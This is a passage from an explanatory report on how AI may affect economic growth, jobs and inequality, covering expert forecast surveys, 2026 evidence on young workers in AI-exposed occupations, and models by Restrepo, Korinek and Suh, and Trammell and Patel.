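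The lowest forecast is Acemoglu's, from 2024. He estimates that AI could help with 20 percent of tasks and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Korinek and Suh consider a scenario where machines can do every task within 20 years and growth reaches 18 percent a year. Much of the gap between these forecasts therefore comes from how capable each assumes AI will be. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) likewise lists the kinds of work AI can do as the first source of disagreement.

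Both conclusions can be right, because Cunningham compared models built on their authors' own assumptions about AI, while Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same three scenarios. Arithmetic also helps explain why the last row in the table is so small. Suppose one economist gives rapid AI a 5 percent chance and another gives it 25 percent. If rapid AI adds one percentage point to growth, roughly what the pooled forecasts for 2030 imply, their overall forecasts differ by 0.2 points. If it adds 20 points, they differ by 4 points. Disagreement about the odds of rapid AI has little effect on this panel's overall forecasts because the panel expects rapid AI to change growth little. This would not hold for people who think explosive growth is possible. The researchers also capped the pooled growth forecasts at 10 percent a year to limit the influence of outliers, although some experts had forecast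 much more.

Each scenario combines programming, research and robotics, so two people who assume rapid progress may still picture AI with different abilities. The researchers acknowledge this but think it had little effect, because the written explanations suggest that most people read the scenarios in similar ways.

A bigger difficulty is that the scenarios stop in 2030. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 11.6 percent of the variance in participation forecasts for 2030 and 39.7 percent for 2050. Some of the increase may come from disagreement about how AI will develop in the 2030s and 2040s, so the finding is more reliable for 2030 than for 2050.

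A separate survey in February 2026 provides some support for it. The researchers put a shorter version of their questions to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose 54 economists gave rapid AI progress a median chance of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main study. But their median growth forecast for 2030 was the same, at 2.5 percent, and their forecast for 2050 was only half a percentage point higher.

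### Policy preferences

The researchers also asked about six policies. Among economists, 71.8 percent supported retraining for workers displaced by automation, worth up to $25,000 a year for two years. Fewer supported a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult (37.4 percent) or a guaranteed federal job (13.7 percent). Support among the public was much higher for the job guarantee (57.1 percent) and somewhat higher for basic income (47.9 percent).

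Predicted effects on employment do not explain this order. Economists expected the job guarantee to raise labor force participation the most, by one percentage point in 2030, or two if AI advances rapidly. They expected retraining to raise it by half as much and basic income to lower it by two points. Many also disliked the 15 percent sales tax that would pay for basic income.

The question about support for the six policies did not specify a scenario, so the answers mostly reflect the ordinary future that economists expect. Some respondents wrote that basic income would become inevitable if AI advanced rapidly, and several economists worried that AI might then improve faster than workers could retrain. None of the policies was aimed at preventing a catastrophe, so the answers can't show how much priority economists would give to preventing one.

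### Criticisms of the study

The most pointed criticism comes from *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), by a superforecaster who took part in the survey. The forecaster puts the chance of rapid progress at 49 percent, gives a median forecast of 32 percent annual growth from 2030 to 2050, and argues that many of the survey's forecasts will prove too cautious by a factor of about ten. In the forecaster's view, most respondents relied too much on past growth rates and ignored how AI could speed up adoption. A company staffed mostly by AI systems would not have to wait for older firms to change, and it could add AI workers as fast as it could buy computing power. Karger and colleagues accept that their respondents may have relied too much on history, because the survey displayed past data prominently.

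The same critic suspects that the AI company employees who see the largest effects were too busy to answer. The researchers listed about 2,200 industry professionals, including duplicates, and 30 completed the survey. Among all the experts they contacted, about 3 percent finished. Reweighting by experience and continent can't correct the bias that would result if people with unusual views about AI were less willing to spend a day on the questions.

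It is also unclear how literally economists took the rapid scenario. According to the researchers, respondents who departed from the scenario usually imagined AI progressing faster in mental work and slower in robotics. But economists expected white-collar workers to remain about a fifth of the labor force until 2050, even if AI could outperform clerks, paralegals and programmers at no greater cost by 2030. Under the same scenario, they expected people to use generative AI in only 24 percent of working hours in 2030. These answers are consistent if adoption takes decades, but businesses would have to be very slow to adopt AI that was at least as good as their staff and no more expensive.

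With rapid AI, economists expected the median household's income to rise to $100,000 by 2050 and labor's share of output to fall from 55 to 45 percent. *Groupthink* objects that they didn't explain how both could happen, but the two forecasts are compatible. At the economists' growth rates the economy would more than double, so total labor income would rise by almost 90 percent despite the smaller share. The post's criticism of how the questions were worded is more persuasive. Respondents had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would choose, which is a confusing way to ask members of the public what they think.

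Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the study and also funds research on catastrophic risks from AI. The main forecasts are not alarming, so it is hard to argue that the funding biased the study toward alarming results.

### How the forecasts look in December 2026

AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics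 until about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

Todd, a writer who had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, chose which forecasts to score, including some of Todd's own. Progress has still been slower than the most aggressive forecasts predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of extremely fast progress and found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July.

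AI has already passed the slow scenario in mental work, four years early, and its mathematical results resemble the research described in the rapid scenario. Robotics is harder to judge, because success in mathematics doesn't show that a robot can work in any home. Still, an economist answering today would have good reason to give the slow scenario much less than 38.6 percent.

That alone would not change the economic forecasts much. If economists moved all of that 38.6 percent to the rapid scenario and kept their other answers, expected growth in 2030 would rise by about half a percentage point, because their median forecasts for the two scenarios are 2.0 and 3.3 percent. Expected participation in 2050 would fall by about 1.6 points, or some 4 million people. For the forecasts to change much more, economists would also have to revise their views on how capable AI affects an economy.

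Some early evidence suggests that AI adoption is running ahead of forecasts. Todd reports that people were using AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 percent. The economists in the survey expected about 10 percent of working hours by 2030, which now looks low if the two measures are comparable. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

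Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that GDP and employment would not yet show large effects from AI. This fits the economists' view that adoption takes time, but it does little to refute their critics, because the superforecaster who predicted 32 percent growth also did not expect obvious effects on the economy until about 2030.

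## Job displacement

In May 2026, few of the Clark Center's American panelists predicted substantially higher unemployment. But displacement, the loss of particular tasks or jobs to machines, can have several outcomes besides unemployment.

### From lost tasks to lost livelihoods

Suppose a firm employs 100 bookkeepers and AI automates half of their tasks. If lower prices bring in twice as many clients, the bookkeepers lose tasks but keep their jobs. If the firm needs only 80 of them, 20 lose their jobs. This causes lasting unemployment if they are still searching a year later, but not if they find similar work within three months. If they accept two-thirds of their old pay or give up looking, they suffer a lasting loss that does not show up in the unemployment rate.

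The firm can also shrink to 80 employees by not replacing people who leave. It then lays nobody off, and the harm falls on the 20 people it would otherwise have hired. Most of the evidence of harm from AI so far concerns reduced hiring of this kind.

### The argument against lasting unemployment

Farming employed about four in ten American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than two in a hundred today, without leaving the rest unemployed. To explain this, economists argue that automation cuts the cost of production, and that customers, owners or workers spend the savings. Part of that spending goes to things that people still make, so workers move into making them. New tasks for people also appear, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, and these offset the displacement.

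The size of the cost savings matters because a machine can replace a worker without making anyone much richer. If software does a $30 hour of work for $28, it frees only $2 to spend elsewhere, but if it does the work for $1, it frees $29. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of business spending, finds that the firms most exposed to AI replaced $1 of labor with $0.03 of AI, though it notes that total demand for labor could still rise. These savings grow as AI gets better and cheaper.

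The savings are less certain to be spent on human work. Owners who put their profits into data centers mostly buy chips, buildings and electricity. A central bank can cut interest rates to support total spending, but it has little control over how much of that spending pays for labor.

Workers displaced by machines depend on finding work that machines can't do. Former farmhands found jobs in factories and offices because tractors could not assemble cars or keep accounts. If AI can also do the work that people would move to, spending may shift to that work without creating many jobs. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that this point is still some way off. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that McCrory called AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged" and noted that there is no occupation in the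 US Labor Department's catalog in which Claude, the company's AI, handles every task.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a hopeful version of the same argument in May 2026. If AI does 90 percent of a job, people can spend all their time on the other 10 percent and become ten times as productive. But customers would have to buy ten times as much to keep everyone employed, and people would have that work only until AI can do it too.

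AI chatbots are already creating new tasks for some workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in late 2024. About 17 percent of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with about 8 percent of those whose employers did nothing to promote them. The new tasks included drafting content, checking AI's work and fitting the tools into office routines.

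However, AI could take over the new tasks too. People will be paid to check an AI's drafts, for example, only as long as no other AI can do it as well for less. The number of jobs that new tasks support also depends on how quickly machines learn them. Suppose new tasks create work for a million people every year. If machines need 30 years to learn each task, 30 million people will do this work at any time. If machines need three years, only 3 million will. Reinstatement would continue at the same pace but support a tenth as many jobs, and workers would have to retrain every three years.

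### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

Some economists expect people to keep working even if AI is better at everything. They rely on the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in the 19th century to explain trade between countries. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing takes time away from surgery. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* by Benzell and Fradkin describes a common version of the argument, in which superhuman AI trades with people as people might trade with ants.

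The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much the work will pay. Suppose one unit of computing can do either an hour of bookkeeping or $50 worth of drug research. If the number of computers is fixed, using a unit for bookkeeping means giving up $50 worth of research, so a client would have to pay at least $50 for that hour. A human bookkeeper can then charge up to $50 an hour and still be cheaper, provided the client values the work that highly.

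If anyone can build and run another unit for $2, investors will add computers as long as each brings in more than that, and competition will push the price of a unit down to $2. From then on, no bookkeeper can earn more than $2 for the same hour, because a client asked for $3 will use a computer instead. Comparative advantage still ensures that the bookkeeper has useful work to do, but the cost of computing limits the pay.

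A worker whose wage falls to $2 an hour may still be able to buy as much as before. If AI can do all the other work in the economy just as cheaply, a meal that takes half an hour of labor will include only $1 of labor cost. But AI can't make more land, and data centers compete with housing and farms for it. A bookkeeper could then afford more accounting, software and perhaps meals, but less housing. If the law sets a minimum wage of $10, or if people can't live on $2, workers will be out of work rather than poorly paid.

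### Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed"

Pascual Restrepo of Yale, who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, gives the fullest economic treatment of this problem in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He examines what happens to wages in the long run if artificial general intelligence makes it possible to do every kind of valuable work with computing, and the supply of computing keeps growing without limit.

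In Restrepo's model, the amount of each kind of work done is X = L + Q/α, where L is human labor, Q is the computing assigned to the work and α is the computing needed to match one unit of labor. Restrepo includes physical work, reasoning that AI can control machines. The model also covers work that seems to need a human touch, such as therapy, for which α may be very high but not infinite.

Restrepo then separates work into two types. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, unless that work becomes infinitely valuable. It can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include the arts, hospitality and customer support. (Restrepo suspects that academic economics belongs with these.)

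In the long run, computers do at least part of all bottleneck work. If AI specialized in some of this work and left the rest to people, as Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage might seem to imply, the work done by AI would keep expanding with the supply of computing. The work done by people would stay the same size and limit economic growth, so it would eventually become worthwhile to assign computers to that work too. Trade theory has a similar case, in which a country with enough resources produces both goods itself and sets their relative price.

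Once computers can relieve every bottleneck, people and computing simply add together. If all work is of the bottleneck type, output is

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is now total computing, H is the amount of computing that would replace all human workers, and A is the output from one more unit of computing. Each worker earns A times the computing that the worker's labor saves. If A is 1 and H is 100, workers together earn 100 whether Q is 100 or 9,900. Their share of income falls from half to 1 percent, and as computing grows it approaches zero. Supplementary work offers no escape from the limit, because whenever its pay rises above the cost of automating it, companies will automate it.

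Restrepo's most surprising result is that AI does not lower workers' total wages in absolute terms. Some workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, and in a competitive economy they will not accept less than they could earn there.

The argument has the same weakness, because anyone who starts a zone without AI needs land and energy and has to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, and replies that AI would help expand these resources and that wages plus the returns to land would rise in any case. But people who own no land would receive only the wages, which could fall even if the combined total rose. The result also covers only total wages, so it allows large losses for particular workers.

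Workers' losses from automation depend on what limits it. If computing is scarce, companies automate each task only when it becomes worth the expense, and total wages rise smoothly, although workers in a given occupation can have temporary setbacks. If computing is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly automate a task. Workers may earn large premiums for the tasks AI can't yet do, but once it can do the last of them, their pay drops abruptly to the cost of computing.

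Restrepo's paper puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and the human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the world's computers would match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. That suggests computing could stay scarce for a long time. But the figures are a poor guide to when wages would reach the limit, because AI may need far less computing than a brain to do a particular job, as it already does for arithmetic.

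In Restrepo's model, nobody is involuntarily unemployed, because wages fall until employers want everyone who is willing to work. The paper's title refers to how little the economy would depend on human work. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but the economy in the model would barely be affected. The model gives no date or probability for such an economy, so an economist can accept the whole model and still expect ordinary labor markets for decades.

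### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most discussed evidence that AI already affects employment. It uses payroll records from ADP, and its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with, then compares employment in these groups by age.

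The first version of the study, published in August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative fall in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after adjusting for other changes at each firm. The August 2026 version uses a simpler measure. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of this age group has fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points, not the six suggested by comparing the 13 and 19 percent figures.

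The employment gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI appears among young workers but not older ones, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by 4 percent. Departures of young workers fell in exposed and unexposed occupations alike, so the gap came from hiring. Base pay barely changed. The declines in young workers' employment were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks, with no similar pattern where they use it mainly to assist their own work.

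Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Education is the most serious difficulty in attributing them to AI. In the sample they use for these tests, employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. When they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap falls to 9 points. When they also account for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points, with a margin of error from about 19 points less growth to 3 points more.

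A weaker market for graduates, rather than AI, could explain the widening gap between occupations exposed to AI and those that aren't. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. The gap had already begun to open before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The economists point out in reply that it had returned to about its earlier level by late 2022, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

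Researchers can test this more directly in Denmark because they can see which employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers from 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, at 7,000 workplaces, to official records of pay and hours. They compared how pay and hours changed for workers who had adopted chatbots and for similar workers who had not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2 percent in either direction.

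Researchers using Danish records also found a fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use contributed no more to it than others did. This is the best evidence that something besides AI contributed. However, AI may also affect firms that don't use it, for example if they lose customers to firms that do or stop hiring because they expect to automate soon, and comparing the two kinds of firm would miss those effects. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI systems could do long tasks by themselves.

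Studies elsewhere in Europe disagree. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, in *Across the Atlantic*, used online résumé data on large firms up to October 2025 and found that early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI had shrunk by similar amounts in the United States and the European Union. They also describe a British study that found fewer junior hires and a Finnish one that found almost no effect. The similar declines make a purely American explanation less likely, but they do not show that AI was the cause, because interest rates also rose in both places.

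### Unemployment, participation and pay

The evidence on unemployment is weaker. An October 14, 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In March, Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) reported no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, though it found signs of slower hiring of young workers. A July update by Anthropic's McCrory also found no relative rise. The national unemployment rate was then 4.2 percent, and McCrory did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year.

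Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. McCrory's findings make the one-year end of that timeline look wrong, but the forecast runs until 2030. In June 2026, Amodei said lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

Summer 2026 was a good time to look for an effect of AI on jobs, because a new class of graduates was entering a labor market where AI was widely used. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compared graduates aged 22 to 25 that summer with graduates of the same age in the previous four summers, with older graduates, and with young people without degrees. It found no significant rise in unemployment. A broader rate that included people who wanted a job but were not searching was nearly two percentage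 points higher, but it did not show an increase over time either. The national survey used in the study covers relatively few recent graduates, so the study could have missed a moderate rise.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a November study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. These workers are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs faster. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovickova and Macaluso, 2026) reports a similar slowdown in job finding among exposed workers.

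Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define exposure. In *All Quiet on the AI Front*, the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, tried several measures. Most showed no clear difference in unemployment, but two showed a relative increase of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points among the most exposed workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely mainly on one of those two.

Unemployment by occupation is also a poor way to detect missing entry-level jobs, because statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job and first-time job seekers don't have one. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, Dallas Fed, 2026) traces lower employment in highly exposed occupations mainly to fewer young people moving straight into work from outside the labor force. The national unemployment rate hardly reacts because young workers' employment share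 in these occupations fell only from 16.4 to 15.5 percent between November 2022 and September 2025, and their age group makes up only about 9 percent of the labor force.

EIG found that workers exposed to AI were no more likely than others to leave the labor force. Economists' forecasts that participation will fall by millions of people are about later decades, so EIG's finding does not contradict them.

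Studies disagree about AI's effect on pay. The Danish and ADP studies found almost no change. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found 6.7 percent lower real wage growth after 2023 in those that use AI heavily, with no effect on employment. It estimates the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The estimated effect is largest for the lowest earners, whose wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so part of it may reflect the end of that boom rather than AI.

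The newest national figures show a labor market with few layoffs and little hiring. Gould's *A weakening labor market* reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment fell to 4.0 percent. Goldman Sachs believes AI layoffs are only delayed and expects another year of low hiring and low firing, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). The long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025. However, the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) shows that for most groups the long-term unemployed make up a larger share of job seekers than before the pandemic.

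A November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would imply. Irwin and Brown (*1m+ missing jobs*, 2026) note that the report's researchers also blame higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic hiring. The estimate assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate, so it does not show how much of the shortfall is due to AI.

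### Why displacement ranks high without mass unemployment

Displacement can do great damage while barely raising the unemployment rate. If AI displaced 3 million American workers evenly over five years, and each took six months to find a new job, about 300,000 of them would be unemployed at any one time. That would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the national rate. If each then earned $20,000 a year less for a decade, they would lose $600 billion in pay after returning to work.

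Those losses would fall on a small number of people with little insurance against them. Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market* names office support, finance and media among the occupations where wages could drop sharply. American unemployment insurance typically replaces less than half of a worker's pay, for at most 26 weeks, and more than a quarter of job seekers in August 2025 had been looking for longer than that. An economist who is sure the country as a whole will gain can still rank this harm first, because the people who lose may receive none of the gain.

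Job displacement also ranks high on likelihood and tractability. Some displacement is nearly certain, economists can measure it, and governments have experience with retraining and wage insurance. The slowdown in junior hiring is a longer-term concern, because people become senior accountants and programmers by first doing junior work. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, has asked where future senior leaders would come from if those jobs disappeared, EconoTimes reports.

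Economists can rank displacement first without believing that AI will leave most people without work. But the category includes that possibility, and the usual remedies suit only milder displacement. Retraining helps when there are other jobs that AI can't do more cheaply. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents, proposes using the gains from AI to pay for jobs in caregiving, education and public services. In a world like Restrepo's, such jobs could still exist, but taxpayers or customers who insist on a human being would have to fund any pay above the cost of computing.

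## Inequality and the falling labor share

Even if AI leaves most people in work, it can change how income is distributed. Economists distinguish wage inequality, inequality between workers and owners of capital, inequality in household wealth, and inequality between countries. AI could reduce one of these while increasing another.

### Narrower pay gaps, wider income gaps

The best evidence that AI reduces inequality comes from studies of people who do the same job. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that generative AI improved professional writing most among people who started out weaker. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that less experienced staff gained the most in customer support. Ruan cautions that both studies cover narrow tasks over short periods and don't show how workers, firms and customers divide the gains.

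Suppose a new support agent resolves two cases an hour and a veteran four, and AI raises these rates to 3.5 and 4.2. A firm that pays by the case would then pay them much more equally. But a firm could also replace its veterans with cheaper recruits and keep the savings. Pay among its workers would become more equal, while a larger share of the firm's income would go to its owners.

The same can happen across a whole economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes an extreme scenario, with no probability attached, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in professional, sales and office jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other jobs, including electricians' jobs, end up 34 percent higher. The labor share falls from 60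 to 45 percent. Because GDP is 32 percent higher, workers as a whole earn about the same as they would without AI (1.32 × 45 = 59.4, against 60), and owners of capital receive almost all of the gain. The result for manual workers depends on the assumption that robots don't advance quickly before 2030.

Capital income is much less equal than wages. A standard measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which is of little use for building robots or data centers. If wages shrink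 as a part of income, the distribution of income will come to resemble the distribution of wealth. (Wealth may also become more concentrated, as the economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected.)

### When capital takes nearly all income

The division of income between capital and labor depends on how much capital there is per worker and on the elasticity of substitution between the two. The earlier formula for two tasks also works for capital (K) and labor (L):

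Y = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

In a competitive market, each unit of capital earns what the last unit adds to output, which is ½Kʳ⁻¹Y¹⁻ʳ. Multiplying this by K gives capital's total income, ½KʳY¹⁻ʳ. The same steps give ½LʳY¹⁻ʳ for labor. Dividing one by the other leaves

capital's income ÷ labor's income = (K/L)ʳ.

If K and L both start at 1, capital and labor each receive half of all income. If capital per worker then rises a thousandfold and the elasticity of substitution is 1.5, r is 1/3 and capital earns 10 times as much as labor, so its share rises to 10/11, or 91 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and capital earns a thousandth as much as labor, so its share falls to 0.1 percent.

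| Elasticity | Capital's share | Output (from 1) | Total wages (from 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 32 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 91% | 166 | 15 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 99.9% | 500 | 0.5 |

Elasticities just above and just below 1 therefore lead to opposite long-run outcomes. Above 1, capital's share approaches 100 percent as long as capital keeps outgrowing labor, but this can take a long time. At an elasticity of 1.5, capital per worker would have to grow almost a millionfold before capital's share reached 99 percent. Even a thousandfold increase takes about 230 years at 3 percent annual growth, or 42 years at 18 percent.

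As in the two-task example, pay can rise while labor's share falls. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.5, workers earn 30 times what they did before. But if the two are perfect substitutes, a worker is equivalent to one more machine, and adding machines doesn't raise pay.

Past estimates mostly put the elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. Capital's share in rich countries has also stayed between about 20 and 40 percent for most of their history, even though the amount of capital has grown enormously. (By one recent measure of American business it has reached 44 percent.)

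But those estimates describe machines that need people to run them. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers, while a robot that can swing a hammer doesn't need a worker. The elasticity partly reflects which tasks machines can do, so it can change when AI learns new ones. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) derives both outcomes from a single model. If some essential tasks always need people, AI's owners gain for a while, but labor's share later recovers toward its old level. If AI can do every essential task, labor's share goes to zero. The past estimates are a good guide only in the first case.

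### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens to wages before AI can do everything. They break work into small mental operations and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to perform each one. As computing improves, machines can perform increasingly complex ones. The model leaves out reinstatement because they argue that new jobs only recombine existing operations.

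They assume that tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of 0.5 in their simulations. Even so, workers can lose their wage advantage over machines before AI can do every task. Suppose there are 10 units of capital for every unit of labor. As long as machines can do fewer than 10 of every 11 tasks, labor is scarcer in the remaining tasks than capital is in the automated ones, and workers earn more than machines. Beyond that point, the remaining tasks can't absorb all the workers. Some have to compete with machines, and because all workers in the model are alike, everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

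The threshold depends only on capital per worker, not on the elasticity between tasks. In one of the paper's examples, with 10 units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 percent.

In a growing economy, more automation lowers the threshold wage advantage while more capital restores it. Korinek and Suh simulate this race in four scenarios:

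| Scenario | Automation | Growth and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages keep pace |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete; output then grows 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years, and growth takes off sooner |
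| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some stay out of reach | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 as capital accumulates |

The 18 percent growth rate follows from the assumptions. A machine produces half its value each year and loses 10 percent to wear, savers discount the future by 4 percent a year, and a factor of 2 represents their reluctance to postpone consumption. Growth is then (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.18. If machines produced only 30 percent of their value each year, growth would be 8 percent.

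Faster automation helps workers up to a point. If some tasks always remain for people, the same assumptions imply that automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year raises wages by 2 percent a year in the long run, and automating 9 percent raises them by 18 percent. At 14 percent a year, capital can't keep up with automation and wage growth drops to 8 percent, and above 18 percent a year, wages collapse.

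In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage collapses from about 1.4, the level implied by their starting values, to 0.5, which is what a worker could produce with no machines. In Restrepo's model, total wages can't fall this way because workers could move to a zone without AI. In Korinek and Suh's, though, people in such a zone would have to pay about three times as much as before to rent a machine, because they would be competing with the AI economy for the same machines.

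Economists have long known that machines can lower wages while raising output. Krugman recounts that David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery in 1821 and wrote that it was often "very injurious" to workers, though his principle of comparative advantage now supports hopeful forecasts about work.

Scarce land or minerals would make things worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that takes 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor loses its advantage after 25 years. The fixed resource makes additional capital less useful, so investors stop adding enough capital to offset automation.

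The 5-to-20-year timetable comes from Geoffrey Hinton's estimate in May 2023. If it is counted from that date, the collapse in the aggressive scenario was due in 2026. Studies of American and Danish pay have found effects ranging from almost none to a few percent, so that scenario has already failed, though the 20-year version is still possible.

### Poorer countries

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. Poor countries have many workers who lack good equipment, so importing machines and know-how raises output quickly. According to Trammell and Patel, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that this catch-up growth would end once capital could replace labor.

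Suppose people in one country own $200,000 of capital each and people in another own $20,000. Today a foreign company may build a factory in the poorer country because wages are low there, and the factory then raises wages. Low wages would not attract a company whose factory is run by robots. If the company built there anyway, the profits would still go to its foreign owners. If people in both countries earn the same return and save the same share of their income, those in the first will remain ten times as rich.

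Natural resources can only partly narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Trammell and Patel put the resources' share of world income at around 5 percent, and foreigners own much of what is in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Poor countries would still benefit from cheap medical advice, teaching and software, so their living standards could rise even if the gap remained. But their governments would have few profits to tax at home if foreigners owned both the machines and the AI.

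### "Capital in the 22nd Century"

Trammell and Patel combine these arguments with the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless wars or strong redistribution intervene. Most economists disagreed, because accumulating capital lowers the return on it and raises wages. Trammell and Patel think the critics were right about the past but that advanced AI would end this effect. Almost everything would then eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs.

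Their argument requires that machines can fully substitute for labor. Some jobs could remain, as long as machines can make an alternative to whatever each job produces that customers find close enough. One objection is that people will always want some things from other people, such as live music. If machines made everything else plentiful, a concert ticket might be worth more to people than another doubling of their cars and food. Spending would then shift toward human work, and labor's share could even rise to 100 percent.

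Trammell responds to this objection in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay published by Forethought. His main reply is that inventors keep creating new things to buy. Original Coca-Cola fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, because other companies developed new drinks instead of making more of the old ones. Human company also takes time, so an evening at a concert will mean giving up more as machine-made entertainment improves. Trammell grants that these analogies may fail. After all, people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play far better.

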